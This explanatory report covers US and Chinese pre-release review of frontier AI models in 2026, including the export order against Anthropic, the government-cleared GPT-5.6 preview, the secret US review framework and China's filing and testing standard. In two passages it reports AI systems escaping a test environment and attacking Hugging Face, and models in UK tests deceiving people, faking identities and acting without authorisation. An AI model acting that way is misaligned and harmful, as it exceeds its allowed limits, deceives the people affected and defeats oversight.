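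Anthropic said on 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", but that the order met none of these standards. Amodei had called for such a power, with safeguards against political favouritism, in an essay published days before the order. On 30 June the company repeated its position and asked for regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers.

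### After the order

Kessler gave the clearest official account of what the episode meant for other companies. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. S&P Global reported Kessler's answer that developers are now aware of the "tools at our disposal" for restricting their models if they stay outside the process set up by Trump's order. The order sets no penalty for staying out, but Kessler, who runs the export control system, was now adding one from outside the order. His answer is better evidence of de facto licensing than the anonymous remarks to Axios in June, because he gave it in public to the committee that oversees him.

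In a letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), five Democratic senators asked Lutnick and other officials on 3 August for the criteria for imposing and lifting restrictions and the procedure by which a company can offer evidence or appeal. They also asked what legal authority supports officials' informal requests for changes to a model while its developer faces an export control, and how the government records those requests under the laws on public records and administrative procedure. Fable 5's new classifier is a change of this kind, and the public knows about it because Anthropic chose to describe it.

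A month later, at a meeting of G20 ministers in North Carolina, an interviewer asked Lutnick whether he trusted Amodei. Lutnick replied that Anthropic had "done what we asked" and was "back on the right side," according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026).

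## GPT-5.6: a release limited at the government's request

While Anthropic was negotiating over the export order, OpenAI was showing the same administration its next model, GPT-5.6. Officials asked OpenAI to limit the release, though Commerce never sent it an order. OpenAI opened the model to about 20 companies on 26 June 2026 and released it to the public on 9 July.

Three weeks before the limited launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued in Washington against requiring government approval of new models. He also planned to ask Congress for more money for the Commerce Department's testing, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had previewed GPT-5.6 to officials for a month before the launch, including at Altman's White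 House meetings in early June. The cooperation therefore began before the export order on Anthropic, but the request for a restricted launch became public only after the order.

### The request

The White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy and Office of the National Cyber Director made the request. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Officials had opposed a wider preview of Mythos in the spring, but Anthropic had already decided not to sell that model to the public. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure the safeguards were adequate.

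Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke to Altman on Wednesday 24 June. According to Axios, Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos* cites sources who say he warned Altman on a call not to release the model publicly without the agencies' approval. The two reports probably describe the same conversation, and both rely on unnamed sources. Neither says Lutnick mentioned export controls, though he had signed the order against Anthropic twelve days earlier.

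Altman told his staff about the limited release in a memo the same day, Thursday. He wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period", The Information's *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model Over Security Concerns* reported. OpenAI's public launch post, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), used softer wording, describing a small group of trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government".

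Approving each name gives officials a veto, which they would not have if OpenAI only notified them by sharing a list. Altman's memo is better evidence of how the arrangement worked, because he was explaining it to the people who had to carry it out. Axios also reported on launch day that the government had approved the participants. But no report mentions a company that officials turned down, and *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* says OpenAI did not disclose the partners' names or what kinds of organisations they were. It is therefore unclear whether officials screened the companies or approved them as a formality.

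OpenAI objected to the arrangement in the post that announced it. It did not want "this kind of government access process" to "become the long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from users, developers, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It accepted the process for now because it saw this as the strongest path to a broad release within weeks, and because it wanted to help the administration build a repeatable process under Executive Order 14409. Axios reports that OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release, but had not expected the government to approve each customer or the launch group to be so small. OpenAI had its own reasons for releasing the model in stages, so it objected mainly to the government's control of the customer list.

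### What the clearance consisted of

On Tuesday 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved a broad launch. Late that night OpenAI announced that it would release GPT-5.6 to everyone on Thursday. CAISI had done the additional testing, and OpenAI had sent technical experts who stayed in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026).

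A White House official then denied any approval, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on the timing and scope of a release "rest entirely with the companies". But *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.* (Smillie, 2026) reported that OpenAI said it had received a green light from US government leadership. The official was right that no law required permission. The claim that companies alone decide the timing and scope is harder to believe, because OpenAI had said publicly on 26 June that it was limiting the release at the government's request.

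It is unclear who gave the approval. The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* says the Commerce Department signed off, but it relies on Axios, whose source said only that the testing took place there. Altman said he had dealt with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, but did not say that either made the decision. No letter like the two Lutnick sent to Anthropic has surfaced, so the approval may have been given by phone, by email or in a meeting.

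The reports also don't explain what CAISI tested during the preview, what result would have delayed the launch or whether any other agency had to agree. CAISI probably tested cyber capability, given the reason officials gave for stepping in. The Next Web also mentions biology.

Altman told CNBC on 9 July that OpenAI had made "many changes" during a "collaborative back and forth", but he didn't describe any of them. Some may have loosened safeguards rather than strengthened them, since OpenAI had planned to use the preview to find out where its safeguards were blocking legitimate work. Anthropic, which was under a legal order, described its new classifier and listed its promises, so the public knows more about the terms of that compulsory case than about those of OpenAI's voluntary one.

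Altman thought government testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick". The GPT-5.6 process was fairly quick, taking 13 days from limited to general release. He expected the next round to go more smoothly because OpenAI now understood the process. A developer who has never been through it cannot get that understanding from reading a rule.

### Why OpenAI agreed

Nobody had stated a penalty for refusing, but OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose two models overnight. Someone close to Anthropic said officials had approved one of them. If that account is right, informal approval from one set of officials was not enough protection, and OpenAI had good reason to want every relevant agency's agreement before it launched.

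OpenAI also had more to lose by refusing than by cooperating. Altman hoped for a general release a "couple of weeks later" if the company cooperated. If it went ahead anyway, it risked a shutdown of unknown length after customers had already built the model into their products. Even a small chance of that could outweigh a short delay. The weak legal basis for such an order would not have helped much, because Anthropic's models had been offline for two weeks by then and no court had ruled on the question. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, compared the unexplained use of export powers to a "Sword of Damocles" over every lab and predicted that companies would slow down their releases.

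The arrangement also had benefits for OpenAI. The company said the government supported its plans for a wider launch, provided the extra testing period raised no concerns. The Next Web's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* pointed out that official involvement in a release also gives a company some political cover if something goes wrong. But each week in preview gave rivals more time to court the business customers OpenAI wanted.

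Government contracts are a more speculative explanation. OpenAI had made a deal with the Pentagon earlier in the year. Altman told employees on 3 March that he hoped having the best models would encourage the government to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them", according to Business Today's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman addresses staff over Pentagon deal* (2026). The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed how badly such a relationship could go. OpenAI therefore had a general reason to stay on good terms with Washington, but none of the reporting connects the Pentagon deal to GPT-5.6.

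OpenAI also had security reasons for a staged release. The GPT-5.6 family had three versions: Sol, the strongest; Terra, for everyday work; and Luna, the cheapest. On ExploitBench, a test of attacking software flaws, OpenAI found Sol competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much output. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some components of an attack, but did not build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore rated it below "Critical", the highest level in its risk framework. OpenAI said it staged the release partly because benchmarks cannot capture every way people might use a model.

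OpenAI already had this concern before GPT-5.6. It had planned to keep an earlier model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, from the general public and give it first to selected "cyber defenders", Robert Hart reported for The Verge. In September it also staged the release of its Astra model, which it said had reached the critical level for cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), the company planned to release Astra broadly and initially limit only its most powerful cyber capabilities to trusted testers.

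OpenAI restricted only part of Astra, which it rated Critical, but in June it had restricted all three versions of GPT-5.6, which it rated lower. Without the government's request, it would probably have given more customers early access to GPT-5.6. The company's own caution can explain a phased release, but not why the government approved the customers or why there were only about 20.

### The government's reasons

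The administration's explanation, that GPT-5.6 was as capable as Mythos, is plausible for Sol, whose test results support it. But Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) noted that when OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, which also rivalled Mythos, on 22 June, it met much less resistance than Anthropic had. This was probably because GPT-5.5-Cyber was for vetted users, whereas OpenAI wanted to sell GPT-5.6 to everyone.

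The explanation fits the smaller versions less well. OpenAI describes Terra as performing about as well as GPT-5.5, which was already on the market, and Luna is weaker still. But in its system card, the technical document published with the models, OpenAI describes both Terra and Sol as able to find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits, so officials had some reason for caution about Terra. They may also have wanted to avoid clearing one company's whole product line while its main rival's was off the market, though no official has said so.

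OpenAI's own statements establish that the request changed the release, but not how much of its cooperation came from fear. A company that feared an export order would have acted and written much like one that shared the officials' worries. Jeffrey Kessler's July testimony about the "tools at our disposal" shows that a senior official was willing to use the threat in public, but it came after OpenAI had already agreed.

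### A reported request to pause research

The New York Times reported on 3 December 2026 that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their internal work on cryptography and to confine any further research to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the story, which relied on unnamed people and dated the request to some weeks earlier.

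*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had been telling the government since the summer that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China would steal the work. VandeHei also reports that the administration asked for a pause, but says it is unclear whether every lab complied.

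OpenAI did restrict some of this research. In mid-November, its research chief, Mark Chen, told staff to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems that might break cryptography, and warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". The NSA reportedly made its request around the same time. Without exact dates, outsiders cannot tell whether Chen was carrying out the request, anticipating it or acting on his own judgment.

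In a joint statement on 5 December, the two companies confirmed that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They said the flaws posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. They also said they had reported the findings promptly and consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when". According to the statement, they were restricting access to the findings, withholding their methods and adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

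The companies neither confirmed nor denied the reported request, and they announced no pause. Their statement mostly stresses cooperation, but it cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, which reads as a polite objection to a pause. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that three days later the NSA disputed that it had asked for one. With GPT-5.6, by contrast, OpenAI had confirmed the request on the day of the launch. A pause in research is also much harder to see from outside than a delayed product, so a company might comply fully and leave no public sign of it.

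Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, issued his own statement on 5 December. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes him as calling it critical that the companies act responsibly "as they committed in the historic White House Accord". OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies had signed the accord, a set of voluntary commitments on AI safety, on 29 September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Clayton treated the voluntary accord as a promise the companies had to keep, though he made no threats. This gives officials another way to press companies to comply with a request, since they can now accuse a company that refuses of breaking its word.

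VandeHei also reports that the NSA sometimes slows unreleased models and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He likens the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime", though he approves of its involvement. He names no models beyond the public cases and gives no source for the claim, so it is weaker evidence than Altman's memo. If he is right, the White House official's assurance in July that no permission was "required or granted" no longer describes the system.

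## The unpublished US review framework of August 2026

Executive Order 14409 gave US agencies until 1 August 2026 to turn one-off reviews, like those of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, into a standing framework. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. White House staff went over the framework with AI companies the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cites three people familiar with the discussions, who said the White House did not plan to publish it and would share the details only with participating companies.

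Almost everything known about the framework's contents comes from reporters' anonymous sources, who attended those meetings or heard about them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) has the fullest account. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three sources on the treatment of open models, and *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites someone familiar with the briefing. The accounts agree on the main points, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the sources were all describing the same few meetings and some may be the same people.

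The government has confirmed a little more in court. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued for the framework's text on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the law that lets anyone request federal records. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), part of the White House, refused to release anything but supplied an index of the withheld records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index, which lists a seven-page Word document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".

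The table sorts the main points by how they became known.

| Question | Best available answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Is the framework finished? | Yes; the text runs to seven pages and is dated 31 July | Official statement and index of withheld records |
| Must developers take part? | No | Official text of the order |
| Who runs the reviews? | Officials from several bodies, with no single agency in charge | Reported leak (Axios) |
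| Who receives the names of proposed trusted partners? | ONCD | Official explanation in the index |
| Which models are covered? | Closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks | Reported leak (Axios) |
| Are open models covered? | Not for now | Reported leak (Axios; Dahlkamp and colleagues) |
| How long does a review last? | Up to 30 days | Official text of the order; leaks suggest the framework keeps the limit |
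| When do developers submit a model? | As close to launch as possible | Reported leak (Axios; Nolan) |
| What happens to a developer that refuses? | Possibly export controls | Inference from a Commerce official's testimony in July |

### Which models it covers

Under the order, a model is covered if its cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. The leaked definition instead refers to a "national security risk", which could include help with biological weapons, a capability the order's threshold does not measure. People briefed on the framework told Axios that it did not clearly define "state of the art" or a national security risk. The classified benchmark may clarify both terms, but developers cannot look it up. Theresa Payton, a chief information officer in the Bush administration, said that nobody really understands what would put a model in the "penalty box", according to *SCOOP*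 (Mitchell, 2026) in The Daily Signal, a conservative news site.

What counts as "state of the art" also changes as models improve. If officials apply the term literally, a model as good at hacking as Mythos would no longer be covered once several better ones were on sale, even though it would be no less dangerous. A fixed threshold, on the other hand, would eventually cover ordinary products.

The framework exempts open models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can download and modify them. The exemption depends on openness, not price, although Dahlkamp and colleagues describe these as lower-cost models. A cheap closed model could still be covered, though Axios' sources expected many companies with less advanced systems to fall outside the framework. The text reportedly states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. Officials told companies on 4 August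 that they were considering adding open models later, according to Mitchell.

Officials have not publicly explained the exemption. One practical reason is that open models did not yet match the best closed American ones, so few would have counted as state of the art. A voluntary American scheme would also have little influence over Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot AI, the Chinese developers whose open models, Nolan writes, worry US officials most.

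But early review matters more for an open model than for a closed one, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, and users can remove the safeguards. Anthropic, by contrast, switched off Fable 5 within hours. The safety of exempting open models therefore depends on how far they lag behind closed models in capability.

Lobbying may also have contributed to the exemption. Nvidia is a leading American developer of open models, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick the week before the briefing, which Nvidia staff attended. None of the reports shows that Huang asked for the exemption, and some developers of open models disliked it because they did not know whether they could submit a model voluntarily and feared that customers would prefer closed models with apparent government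 approval.

### The 30 days

The order puts the government's 30 days of access before a developer gives the model to trusted partners. The leaked accounts describe 30 days before release, which most people would take to mean release to the public. GPT-5.6 spent 13 days with selected partners before its general release. Counting from the start of government access, a model with the same preview could take 43 days to reach the public under the order's wording, compared with 30 days if that period includes the preview.

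Officials reportedly asked for models that were nearly ready to launch rather than early versions. Testers then see roughly what customers will get, including the safeguards. But a developer that learns of a serious problem two weeks before launch has little time to retrain the model. It is more likely to add a classifier, release the model to fewer customers or postpone the launch.

Reviewing only finished models also misses the months when a developer is already using a model internally. In July two OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Mitchell reports that Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. Nolan notes that an unreleased model was partly responsible. A review just before launch would have come too late to prevent this, even if OpenAI had volunteered for one.

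Axios' sources said that during the review "employees would be limited from accessing models", which would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who opened them. Nolan took "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If so, a company that joined the scheme could lose much of the use of its best model for a month.

The rule may instead protect the government's copy of the model. Axios had expected the framework to cover insider risk, confidentiality and intellectual property, and limiting which employees can open a model is an ordinary precaution against theft. Axios' short description is compatible with both readings, but this one fits the order better because the order promises developers that kind of protection.

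It is also unclear who can end a review. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that the White House had not put any one department or official in charge, and that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, Bessent and Lutnick were leading the work jointly. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides what counts as a covered model, so a developer may have to satisfy four offices.

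The order gives no role to CAISI. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that CAISI had been told to take down its May announcement of new testing agreements while the White House worked on the order. CAISI still tested GPT-5.6 in the summer, despite having no formal role.

### Who has seen the text

According to 高, representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, went to the White House on 4 August. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that a variety of smaller companies also attended. However, Nolan's source said only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework. Axios refers to "meetings" in the plural, so different companies may have attended different sessions. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent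 advantage*, reports that developers of open-source models were largely left out.

Reporters also disagree about what the biggest companies knew beforehand. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. But people familiar with the plans told Semafor that these companies and Meta had not yet seen any details on the morning of the briefing (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). The order told agencies to design the framework with developers. Constantin's account would mean that they consulted at least the three largest, while Semafor's would mean that even those companies were mostly just told the result.

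Some participants left the briefing unsure how the process would work, and others told Mitchell that officials expected to revise it as the technology changed. Forlini's sources described the text as a current draft and said there might be another event. The date in the government's index supports the official who called the text final on 3 August, though it could still be revised later.

It was also unclear how the framework applied to allied governments. Axios could not establish whether any of them could qualify as a trusted partner. The European Union declined to comment and the UK did not reply. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unknown whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with other governments.

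Such a restriction would matter to the public as well as to allies, because the UK AI Security Institute publishes some of its findings. Nolan summarises the institute's July tests of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The models created fake identities on the software platform GitHub, manipulated the maintainers of real projects and sent deceptive emails. The institute had given them internet access and turned off key safeguards, so the results do not describe what an ordinary customer would experience. CAISI worked on the US reviews of both models, but its results are not public.

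### Evidence of reviews since June

The index of withheld records is the best official evidence that the government has used the process. It lists 27 emails and one letter from the Commerce Department, totalling 46 pages, that officials sent to AI developers between 25 June and 17 September. Bot Mutiny reports that the index describes these records as identifying trusted partners "cleared for pre-release access to a covered model".

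The government said it withheld these records because the partner names come from confidential customer lists that companies submitted to ONCD for national security purposes. This suggests that a developer proposes customers and officials reply with the names they have cleared, which matches Sam Altman's memo about GPT-5.6. It also makes the White House's claim that companies alone decide the scope of a release even harder to accept, at least for the preview stage.

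The earliest record dates from the day before OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6, five weeks before the framework existed. The index doesn't identify the Commerce letter, but it may be the one of 26 June in which Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for a list of organisations. These dates fit Semafor's expectation that the framework would mirror evaluations already under way. *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* similarly describes an ad hoc review regime that took shape between June and August. Officials seem to have approved partners first and written the framework afterwards.

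Records from after 31 July show that the clearances continued once the framework was complete. The last record is from 17 September, the month in which OpenAI staged the release of Astra. The timing suggests that it may concern Astra, but the government has not disclosed which models or developers the records concern, so it is unclear how many models the 28 messages cover. The descriptions also do not state how many proposed partners officials rejected, how long each review took or what conditions officials set.

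Developers have disclosed some reviews themselves. On 21 July Google said it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, Forlini reports. The framework was not yet complete, and there was no public dispute like those over Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Reviews that go smoothly attract little reporting, so the June cases may not be typical.

### The argument that this is licensing

Critics call the result de facto licensing. The most detailed version of the argument is Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from a think tank close to the Democratic Party. No single action created a licensing system, on this account, but several together did. It has five premises:

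1. The government can take a frontier model off the market at short notice, as it did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June.
2. Developers have reason to think it would do so again if they released a model without agreement.
3. They therefore seek approval and accept conditions that they would otherwise refuse.
4. Officials decide who gets early access, and when a model is ready for everyone, by standards that the public cannot read.
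5. Congress has not authorised any such system.

Nobody disputes that the government took Anthropic's models off the market, but its legal power to do so is doubtful. Jeffrey Kessler's July remark about the "tools at our disposal" is good evidence for the second premise. The claim that Congress never granted a licensing power is also strong. When Protect Democracy asked for records on the framework's legal authority, the government pointed to a single document, a draft executive order of 24 May that includes discussion between ONCD and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. An executive order can only direct agencies to use powers they already have, so it could not create a licensing power.

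The third premise is harder to prove. The think tank is certain that OpenAI took note of what had happened to Anthropic. That is very likely true, but OpenAI had other reasons to cooperate, and its public statements do not show which was decisive.

The evidence for official control is also uneven. It is strong for the preview stage, because Altman's memo and the withheld records both describe officials clearing individual partners. It is weaker for general release, where it consists mainly of the reported approval of GPT-5.6 and VandeHei's unsourced mention of rejected models. A licensing authority must be able to refuse, and the only public example of a refusal is the export order, which lasted 18 days. So "de facto licensing" accurately describes early access to the strongest closed models, but it is a reasonable suspicion, not an established fact, that it applies to every public release.

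The charge comes from the right as well as the left. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was concocting a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime", more arbitrary and burdensome than anything Biden had produced. An anonymous AI executive told Politico it was "a de facto European-style licensing regime" (quoted in The Next Web, 2026). The comparison is inaccurate, because the European Union's AI law does not require prior approval of general-purpose models. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, used the milder term "soft compliance system" in 高's article, but also thought that a company had no room to refuse once the White House decided its model was a security risk.

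The administration replies that participation is voluntary and that the order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement. Both points are true of the text, but they do not answer an argument about practice, and the Center for American Progress notes that the export order followed the disclaimer by less than two weeks. An example of a developer that declined a review, released a covered model and suffered no consequences would be more persuasive. The administration could also point to the exemption for open models, since a government intent on licensing all powerful AI would be unlikely to exempt models it cannot recall after release.

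Many of these critics accept that the government should be able to stop a dangerous model. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and proposes that Congress create a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review. It worries about favouritism, arguing that under secret rules an administration could give early access to the Republican National Committee and deny it to the Democratic National Committee without anyone finding out. It offers no evidence that anything like this has happened, but the example shows why the rules for choosing partners matter even if every review so far has been honest.

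### Publishing the procedure without the benchmark

According to Mitchell, officials have defended the secrecy by citing national security and saying that the document is still evolving. The argument that it is still evolving is weak, because agencies routinely publish guidance and revise it. National security is a good reason to keep the tests secret, since both attackers and developers could exploit a leak.

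Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told Mitchell that "there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark," but none "to hide how the program works." The order supports this distinction. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) points out that the order classifies only the benchmarking process and does not contemplate a classified framework for access and partner selection. But the order doesn't require publication either, as Axios noted.

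Officials could publish a good deal without revealing any test questions. Developers need to know how to submit a model, which office will answer, when the 30 days begin and how to contest a decision. The public has an interest in how officials choose trusted partners. Publishing this information would not help anyone break into a computer network. Naming the partners is a harder case, because it would reveal a developer's customers and attackers would learn which companies hold an unreleased model. Officials could withhold the names and still publish the criteria for choosing partners.

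Senators and campaigners have asked for roughly this. The five Democratic senators who wrote to Lutnick on 3 August asked for the criteria for restricting models. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-sponsored a bipartisan bill on frontier AI, called the decision not to publish disappointing and told Nolan that oversight belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) describes a September letter in which more than two dozen organisations from the left and right urged the White House to release the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the effort. The signatories asked for "the parameters of the process", which is narrower than asking for the benchmark itself.

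Protect Democracy requested the records on 7 August and sued ONCD, the White House science office, the Commerce Department and the Treasury after none of them produced any. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) lists state senator Josh Becker among those who gave declarations in support. The group argued that California was writing its own AI standards without knowing the federal ones, and that investors were making commitments under rules they could not see.

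The science office soon released 132 pages, almost all blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them beyond the names of two officials involved in the discussions. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four categories, including the text of the framework and the documents identifying trusted partners. The administration refused on 30 October, despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

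To withhold the framework itself, the government relied on three FOIA exemptions, which cover national security secrets, information protected by another statute (here the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015) and privileged communications within the government. The national security exemption applies only to properly classified records. Yet Constantin had reported on 3 August that the framework was not classified, and officials went over it the next day with staff from competing companies. Either that report was wrong, officials classified the text later or the exemption does not apply. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed his own request, argued that final agency decisions like this one are "textbook public records".

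Agencies must also release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt material. The government maintained that none of the 60 pages contained such a part. If the leaks are accurate, this is difficult to believe of the framework. One passage reportedly assures developers that nothing in the text restricts open models after release, and publishing that assurance seems unlikely to cause the "grave damage to national security" that the government cited. By early November the text was still secret, and Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions.

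## China: registration before public launch

China reviews AI services before launch under public rules, which include the score a model has to reach. The basic text is the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, released a draft for comment in April 2023. It issued the final version with six other regulators on 10 July, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023), and the Measures took effect on 15 August. More than three years later, they remain in force and are still officially interim.

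Article 17 requires providers of generative AI services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. The Measures define neither phrase. The CAC also runs a separate filing for the AI service as a whole. It bases this filing on the Measures, although Article 17 mentions only the filing of algorithms. *企业AI备案了吗？* (朱 and 吕, 2026), a guide by two lawyers at the firm Jincheng Tongda, treats this service filing as a requirement before launch.

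A company with its own model needs a *filing* with the national CAC. A company whose product only calls a model that already has a filing needs a *registration* with the CAC's local office. Registration is lighter because officials have already examined the underlying model.

The Chinese word for filing, *bei'an*, means putting something on record, and Article 23 deals with administrative permits separately. On paper, a filing is therefore closer to a notification than a licence, but in practice it works as an approval, and officials are open about this. 每日经济新闻's *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全，需要我们共同维护* (2026) reports that the cybersecurity bureau of the Ministry of Public Security called filing an "entry procedure".

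### Who has to apply

Article 2 exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A bank can give its staff an internal assistant without filing, although data protection law still applies to what they type into it. A developer can also train a model, however capable, and use it inside the company without filing.

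The Measures have no threshold for computing power or dangerous capability. A simple homework app has to go through the process if it is open to the public, while a model kept in the laboratory does not, even if it can break into networks. The Chinese system therefore covers far more products than the US framework, but neither covers models in internal use.

The Measures are hard to apply to open models because they regulate services and do not mention model weights. 朱 and 吕 explain that a company usually has to file if it runs an unfiled open model on its own servers and offers it to the public under its own name. A developer that only posts weights for others to download can argue that it provides no service. But most leading Chinese developers of open models also run public chatbots, which do need a filing.

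Foreign services must meet the same rules, and under Article 20 the CAC can have other agencies take technical measures, such as blocking, against those that do not. In November 2026, for example, Apple completed the filing needed to extend Apple Intelligence to tablets and laptops, according to a headline published alongside 第一财经's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

### One application, step by step

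To open a chatbot to the public, a company in Beijing that has trained its own model first assesses the model against the national standard and records the results in a file. The file also covers the model's architecture, the sources and quality of its training data, the user agreement, the test questions and the keywords the service blocks, according to ITBear's *大模型规模化落地加速，2026年企业算法与大模型备案全流程指南* (2026), a guide on a Chinese technology news site.

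The company submits the file to the CAC's Beijing office, which answers applicants' questions by telephone on weekdays. 千龙网's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026) lists the number. Officials can ask for more documents, and 朱 and 吕 describe such requests as a usual part of the procedure.

Officials can also test the chatbot. Under the national standard, regulators and outside evaluators can use the same methods as developers. They read the company's records, interview the person responsible for intellectual property, and type questions into the service. The standard describes what the questions should cover but does not list them, so the company cannot look up what officials will ask.

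The company completes its filing with the national CAC. The Measures set no deadline for a decision and do not oblige officials to explain a refusal. If the filing succeeds, the service receives a filing number and joins a public list, which the CAC updated every two months in 2026. The CAC's notice for September and October, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), requires applications already on the market to show the name and number of the model they use, prominently or on the product's details page.

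If the company had built its chatbot on someone else's filed model, it would have needed only the local registration. Some companies miss that step. 朱 and 吕 describe one that connected its product to a filed model and assumed it had nothing more to do. Local inspectors told it to correct the omission because it was itself offering an AI service to the public.

### What the test measures

The current test is in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), national standard GB/T 45654 from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. It took effect on 1 November 2025, replacing a 2024 technical document. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, and most of the sample sizes are in an appendix "for reference". But its introduction lists filing and registration among its uses, so an applicant would be unwise to treat the numbers as optional.

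| What the evaluator checks | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | Random sample; no fixed size | No more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
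| The model's answers | 1,000 questions checked by hand and 1,000 by software, from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable in each check |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses no more than 5% |

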